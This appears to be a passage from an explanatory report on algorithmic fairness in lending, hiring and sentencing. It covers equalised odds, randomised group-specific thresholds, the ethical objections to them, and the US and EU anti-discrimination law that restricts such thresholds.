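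Some lenders have only a probability that each applicant belongs to a group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that using these probabilities in place of true membership distorts estimates of disparity, and notes that the probabilities may be much less accurate for the smallest groups. It proposes calculating the distortion under a range of assumptions about the probabilities' accuracy, and suggests doing this when choosing group thresholds as well as in audits.

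Xian and Zhao prove that inaccurate probabilities can still be enough for exact fairness if they are multicalibrated. Roughly, this means they are right on average among people with the same predicted risk and predicted group probabilities. Checking this requires a sample with true labels, so the shortage of data on small groups is a problem here too.

### Changes after the thresholds are set

Thresholds that equalise error rates when the lender fits them can stop doing so as applicants or scores change. Suppose every score in a group rises by 10 points because credit bureaus start counting rent payments, while repayment does not change. If the lender with four score bands keeps its threshold at 600 and people are spread evenly within each band, the group moves from (0.30, 0.80) to about (0.33, 0.815), while the other groups stay where they were.

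If fewer people repay but the score distributions of repayers and defaulters stay the same, every group keeps its FPR and TPR. The lender may still want a stricter common point and would then have to refit the rules, as Xian and Zhao note.

Changes are hard to detect in small groups. If a group has 50 repayers a year and its true TPR falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the difference between the two years' estimates has a standard error of about 0.10, as large as the fall. The lender would need about 200 repayers a year for the fall to be twice the standard error. Combining several years of data would reduce the sampling error but mix old conditions with new ones.

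### Variation from the lottery itself

Unlike a fixed threshold, a randomised threshold can give different decisions each time it is applied to the same people. Suppose a group has 50 repayers, of whom 20 are certain of approval, 25 have a 40% chance and 5 have no chance. The expected TPR is 0.60, but the TPR from any one run would typically differ from that by about 0.05.

For new applicants, however, the lottery adds no variance beyond that of a fixed threshold with the same TPR. With 50 repayers, the estimated TPR has a standard error of 0.07 under either rule. All of the variance under the fixed threshold comes from which people happen to apply, while under the lottery in the example, half comes from the people and half from the draws.

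An auditor can remove the half of the variance that comes from the random draws by averaging the repayers' chances of approval instead of counting actual approvals. This lowers the standard error from 0.07 to 0.05, the same improvement as doubling the number of repayers. For this, the lender has to record each applicant's chance of approval as well as the decision.

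## Ethical and legal disputes over group-specific lotteries

Even a lender that estimates every group's error rates correctly has to justify refusing people by lottery, with odds that depend on their race or sex. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have challenged this practice on several grounds, and it is illegal in many settings.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that fairness methods often reach equality by levelling down, which means making decisions worse for one group without making them better for any other. Their example is a lung cancer model that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can first flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but requires extra scans. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the hospital can close any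 remaining gap only by flagging fewer white patients. Doctors then miss more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

Many methods raise one group's true positive rate while lowering another's, because changing the least certain decisions in each group reduces accuracy the least. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which builds fairness into training, on the Adult census data, the true positive rate rose for women and fell for men.

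As an alternative, they propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach some minimum rate but let the rates differ. The next table applies a minimum TPR of 0.50 to the earlier example of four groups, with equal costs and half of each group repaying.

| Group | Repayers approved with no fairness requirement | Under equalised odds | With a minimum TPR of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
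| G1 | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| G2 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| G3 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| G4 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Errors, all applicants | 27.5% | 33.3% | 27.7% |

G4 is at the same point, (1/6, 1/2), under both requirements, so it gains nothing from the cuts in the other three groups. In those groups, 375 of every 1,500 people who would repay miss out on loans they would get under the lender's unconstrained choice. With a smooth score, the minimum rate would not need a lottery either, because G4's point lies on the upper edge of its attainable region.

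Even with the minimum rate, however, repayers in G4 are more than three times as likely to be refused as those in G1, because the lender's score identifies them less reliably. Strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, would count this gap as a wrong even if closing it helped nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and so would reject equality if it made people too much worse off.

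They also accept that levelling down can be right when a group has an unfair advantage in competing for something scarce. Their example is college sport, where few colleges could afford to fund every programme as generously as the most prestigious men's teams, so some of the men's funding must be cut. A similar argument might apply to loans if borrowers in G1 and G4 were bidding for the same houses, because easier credit for G1 would raise house prices for G4. It would not apply to cancer screening, because missing a tumour in one patient does not help another.

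### Who pays when someone loses the draw

Hardt and colleagues reply that equalised odds moves the burden of uncertainty to the decision-maker, which can then invest in better prediction. In their credit study, the lender's profit fell by about a fifth under equalised odds.

The lottery harms applicants as well as the lender. In G1, 300 of the 350 people who score above the stricter threshold would repay, and the lottery refuses about 70 of those 300, so they go without a loan and the lender loses its profit. Any improvement in the score comes too late for them. Future applicants from G1 also depend on how much the lender invests in its data on G3 and G4, because those groups limit the common point.

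The argument about incentives is also a prediction about how lenders behave, for which Hardt and colleagues offer no evidence. A lender might instead stop offering the product, which also satisfies equalised odds. The reply would be more convincing if people who lost the draw received something in return, such as a careful manual review. Equalised odds does not require this, and if the reviews reversed many refusals, the group's error rates would move away from the common point.

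Mittelstadt and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, make a similar argument about incentives. They suggest that developers could deliberately lower a model's performance for the advantaged group, so that a company has no accurate model to sell or use until it works acceptably for everyone. They compare this with Benton County in Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples while the courts considered same-sex marriage. The county's measure was temporary and had a definite aim, and many gay and lesbian residents supported it. A lender can't defend a lottery on the same grounds if it runs the lottery indefinitely and has no plan to improve its score.

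### Whether the case for fair lotteries covers these ones

A second objection is that the lottery is arbitrary, because fixed randomisation ignores differences in score between the two thresholds.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that some lotteries are fairer than always choosing the people with the highest scores. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which a person has when fairness requires that they receive something. If two patients need the same kidney and have survival chances of 51% and 49%, always choosing the first overrides a claim that is almost as strong. Broome's solution is a weighted lottery that meets two conditions:

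- People with stronger claims have better chances.
- Stronger claims do not completely override weaker ones.

Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that it would be very unfair if someone with a trivial claim won such a lottery against someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest claimants receive the good outright and only people near the cut-off enter the draw. They tested this on Swiss unemployment data, using a programme with places for a quarter of applicants. Half the places went to those with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the rest went by lottery to people closest to the cut-off. The share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for a year fell by only 0.8%.

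Supporters of lotteries also argue that if many employers rank candidates with the same software, they may all turn down the same people, and that separate lotteries make this less likely. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, giving up 2% of the expected benefit reduced by over 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

Jain and colleagues do not discuss lotteries whose odds depend on a protected group, and their argument fits such lotteries poorly because it concerns goods too scarce for everyone with a claim. The lender in the four-group example could fund every applicant it considered a good risk, but it refuses some of them only to match the other groups' error rates.

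The lottery also breaks Broome's first condition if the strength of a claim is the applicant's chance of repaying. Among people between the two thresholds, 56% repay in G1 and 46% in G4. Under equalised odds, those in G1 have a 10% chance of approval and those in G4 have a 33% chance, so people with weaker claims do better. Preferential randomisation would not remove such reversals between groups.

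A defender of equalised odds could reply that anyone who would repay has the same claim to a loan, whatever their score. Equalised odds would then give people with equal claims the same average chance in every group. This is probably the best defence of group-specific odds, but it still leaves individuals with very different chances. A repayer in G1 has a 77% chance of a loan if their score is high and a 10% chance if it is not.

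Equalised odds tends to add randomness where predictions are more reliable, because the groups that need a lottery are usually those that the lender predicts better, such as white borrowers in the credit data. This makes it hard to defend the lotteries by appealing to uncertainty. Jain and colleagues, who argue that always following an uncertain prediction is unfair to the people it is wrong about, propose more randomisation where predictions are less reliable.

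Separate draws by several lenders would still help some people. In G1, an applicant below the looser threshold has a 10% chance of approval from each lender, so a 27% chance of at least one approval from three. But with the same draws, people with high scores are no longer guaranteed approval.

Jain and colleagues rule out all lotteries in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant separately, not in competition with others. Their position excludes lotteries like those in the COMPAS case study.

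### Whether unequal error rates show discrimination

Other critics reject equalised odds itself, as well as the group-specific lotteries used to achieve it. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone, unless there is a specific reason not to.

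The main example is screening for diabetes. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans in the data have the disease. If doctors offer a blood test to everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5%, they test 79% of the Asian patients who don't have diabetes and 67% of the white patients who don't. The false positive rates are unequal even though every patient faces the same threshold. To equalise them, doctors would have to withhold the test from some Asian patients at higher risk, test white patients whose risk is too low to justify it, or both.

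The gap arises because the false positive rate depends on everyone without the disease, including people whose risk is far from 1.5%. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether doctors apply the same standard to both groups depends on how they treat patients at the margin, close to the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the greatest benefit produces unequal false positive rates.

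A change in who applies can have the same effect. The lender with four score bands approves 60 of the group's 200 defaulters, an FPR of 0.30. If another 100 people with very low scores apply, all of whom would default, the lender rejects them and the group's FPR falls to 0.20 (60 of 300). Nobody else's decision has changed, but the group's FPR no longer matches the others, so equalised odds would require new thresholds.

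This criticism is strongest when the risk estimates are accurate. In the earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe how a bank could discriminate with a single threshold by basing its scores only on neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. If people of all races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank would still refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. A gap in true positive rates could alert an auditor to this. Adding income and credit history to the scores would address the problem, whereas a lottery would leave the scores as crude as before.

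An auditor can't tell from error rates alone why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues show this with two invented cases. In one, the score combines a person's record with their group, or with something that merely reveals the group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, it uses only income or wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects whether people repay. Most people would judge the first score more harshly. But Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and groups have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test based only on these three gives the same result. They conclude that a violation of equalised odds is a reason to investigate, not proof of unfairness. This view is much closer to the critics' position than using equalised odds as a decision rule is.

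The arguments on both sides depend on reliable outcome data. If police arrest Black offenders more often than white offenders for the same minor crimes, a model trained on arrests overstates the risk for Black defendants. Error rates calculated from arrests are biased by the same arrest patterns, so equalising them would not remove the bias.

The critics accept some uses of group membership. In data from Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with that score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore argue that ignoring sex holds women to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that lending standards that differ by group might be justified if they improved the long-run distribution of wealth. But a lender with that aim would have to estimate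 how its thresholds affect wealth, and could not choose them just by equalising error rates.

### American employment law

A decision-maker can use protected attributes to measure how its decisions affect each group or to decide individual cases. Randomised group thresholds require both uses, but US and European laws restrict the second far more than the first.

American employment law has the clearest rule on group-specific thresholds. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race-norming, the practice of ranking job applicants only against others of the same race. The ban covers group-specific thresholds whether they are fixed or random, because an applicant's odds still depend on race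 or sex. The Act does not define an employment-related test, so a court might have to decide whether a score computed from a CV is one. If it is not, setting applicants' odds by race would still face the general ban on disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected trait.

Employers can also be liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court established this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma for promotion although it had little to do with job performance. The 1991 Act wrote the doctrine into statute. The doctrine does not require equal error rates, and an employer can't satisfy it by giving each race its own cut-off, but the employer can replace the test or change it for everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*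 (2009), the Court ruled that an employer can't discard results because of how racial groups scored unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims. The order also does not authorise group-specific cut-offs.

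American law recognises intersectional groups. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court held that discrimination against Black women can exist even if an employer does not discriminate against Black men or white women. Employers therefore have a reason to measure outcomes for Black women separately, but they are not allowed to set a separate cut-off for this group.

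### New York City's audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. Two sexes and the seven race and ethnicity categories in the city's sample table make 14 intersectional groups.

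The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. For tools that produce a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Neither version measures how well candidates would have done the job, so an audit cannot show whether a tool satisfies equalised odds. In the earlier example, two groups with the same error rates had approval rates of 70% and 55%. In a hiring tool, those rates would give an impact ratio of 0.79 even though the tool satisfied equalised odds.

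The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, though the published figure might help someone who sues under another law. Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude the smallest intersectional groups.

### American credit law

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Act through Regulation B, which generally prohibits creditors from considering race or sex in any part of a credit decision. A lender therefore cannot lawfully set an applicant's odds of approval by either. A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age as a predictor, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.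 Since this permission concerns prediction, it is doubtful that it would cover age-specific lotteries to equalise error rates.

The law restricts collecting data on protected attributes less than using those attributes in lending decisions. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor lending. For other loans, the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* refers to an exception for self-tests, in which creditors check their own compliance. A lender may therefore have the data needed to calculate group thresholds but still be unable to apply those thresholds.

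Until 2026, the federal regulation on credit applications stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, based on *Griggs* (CFPB, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, 2012). In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that it is uncertain whether courts will agree with this reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

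Disparate impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The federal change therefore matters most for products such as credit cards, car finance and personal loans. It gives lenders of these products less legal reason to measure disparities, without giving them more freedom to correct those disparities with thresholds based on race or sex.

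Special purpose credit programmes let lenders offer credit on special terms to disadvantaged groups. They may have been the nearest lawful route to group-specific standards, but under the same rule the CFPB now forbids lenders to define the eligible group by race, colour, national origin or sex.

Predicting an applicant's group instead of asking for it, as Xian and Zhao's method does, is unlikely to solve the problem. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* permits neutral practices, except for criteria that lenders deliberately use as proxies for protected traits. A model that estimates race to set different odds looks very much like such a proxy.

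### American courts and public bodies

Public bodies also face constitutional limits. Courts apply strict scrutiny to government decisions that depend on race and somewhat less strict scrutiny to those that depend on sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing court to use a risk tool that considers sex because doing so made its predictions more accurate. The defendant had challenged the tool on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether it violated equal protection. The court's reasoning about accuracy would do little to justify a lottery used to equalise odds, since the lottery makes predictions less accurate.

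In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but the requirement did not become law. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite the bill as a sign of how far the idea had spread beyond universities.

### European Union law

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A decision-maker can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination by race has no such general defence. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers services offered to the public as well as employment, so a lender that gave an applicant a lower chance of approval because of ethnic origin would probably break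 it.

The directives allow positive action, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex ahead of a better-qualified one. Lotteries with different odds for men and women would often produce the same result. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate statistics. The argument that using sex improves predictions therefore carries less weight in European law than it did with the Wisconsin court. Employers have more flexibility with age, because they can justify some differences in treatment.

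EU law protects intersectional groups less than United States law does. In *Parris* (2016), which concerned a pension rule, the Court of Justice held that a combination of age and sexual orientation could not amount to discrimination if neither ground did so on its own. On that reasoning, a lender that passed fairness tests for race and for sex separately might escape liability for fairness gerrymandering against Black women. The 2023 Pay Transparency Directive recognises discrimination based on sex combined with other grounds, but applies only to pay.

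Developers in the EU also need a legal basis for holding the data. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex or age. A lender can therefore audit by sex and age band fairly easily, but needs a specific exception to add ethnicity.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act let providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for credit scoring and recruitment, process specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the protected data and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The July 2026 amendment began as a European Commission proposal to extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that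 use them.

The permission to process ethnicity data suits a developer who needs the data to estimate each group's ROC curve and then improve the model. It suits randomised thresholds much less well, because the lender would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the thresholds. The permission also does not extend to treating people differently. The AI Act does not require equal error rates, and the ban on direct discrimination applies whatever the data rules allow.
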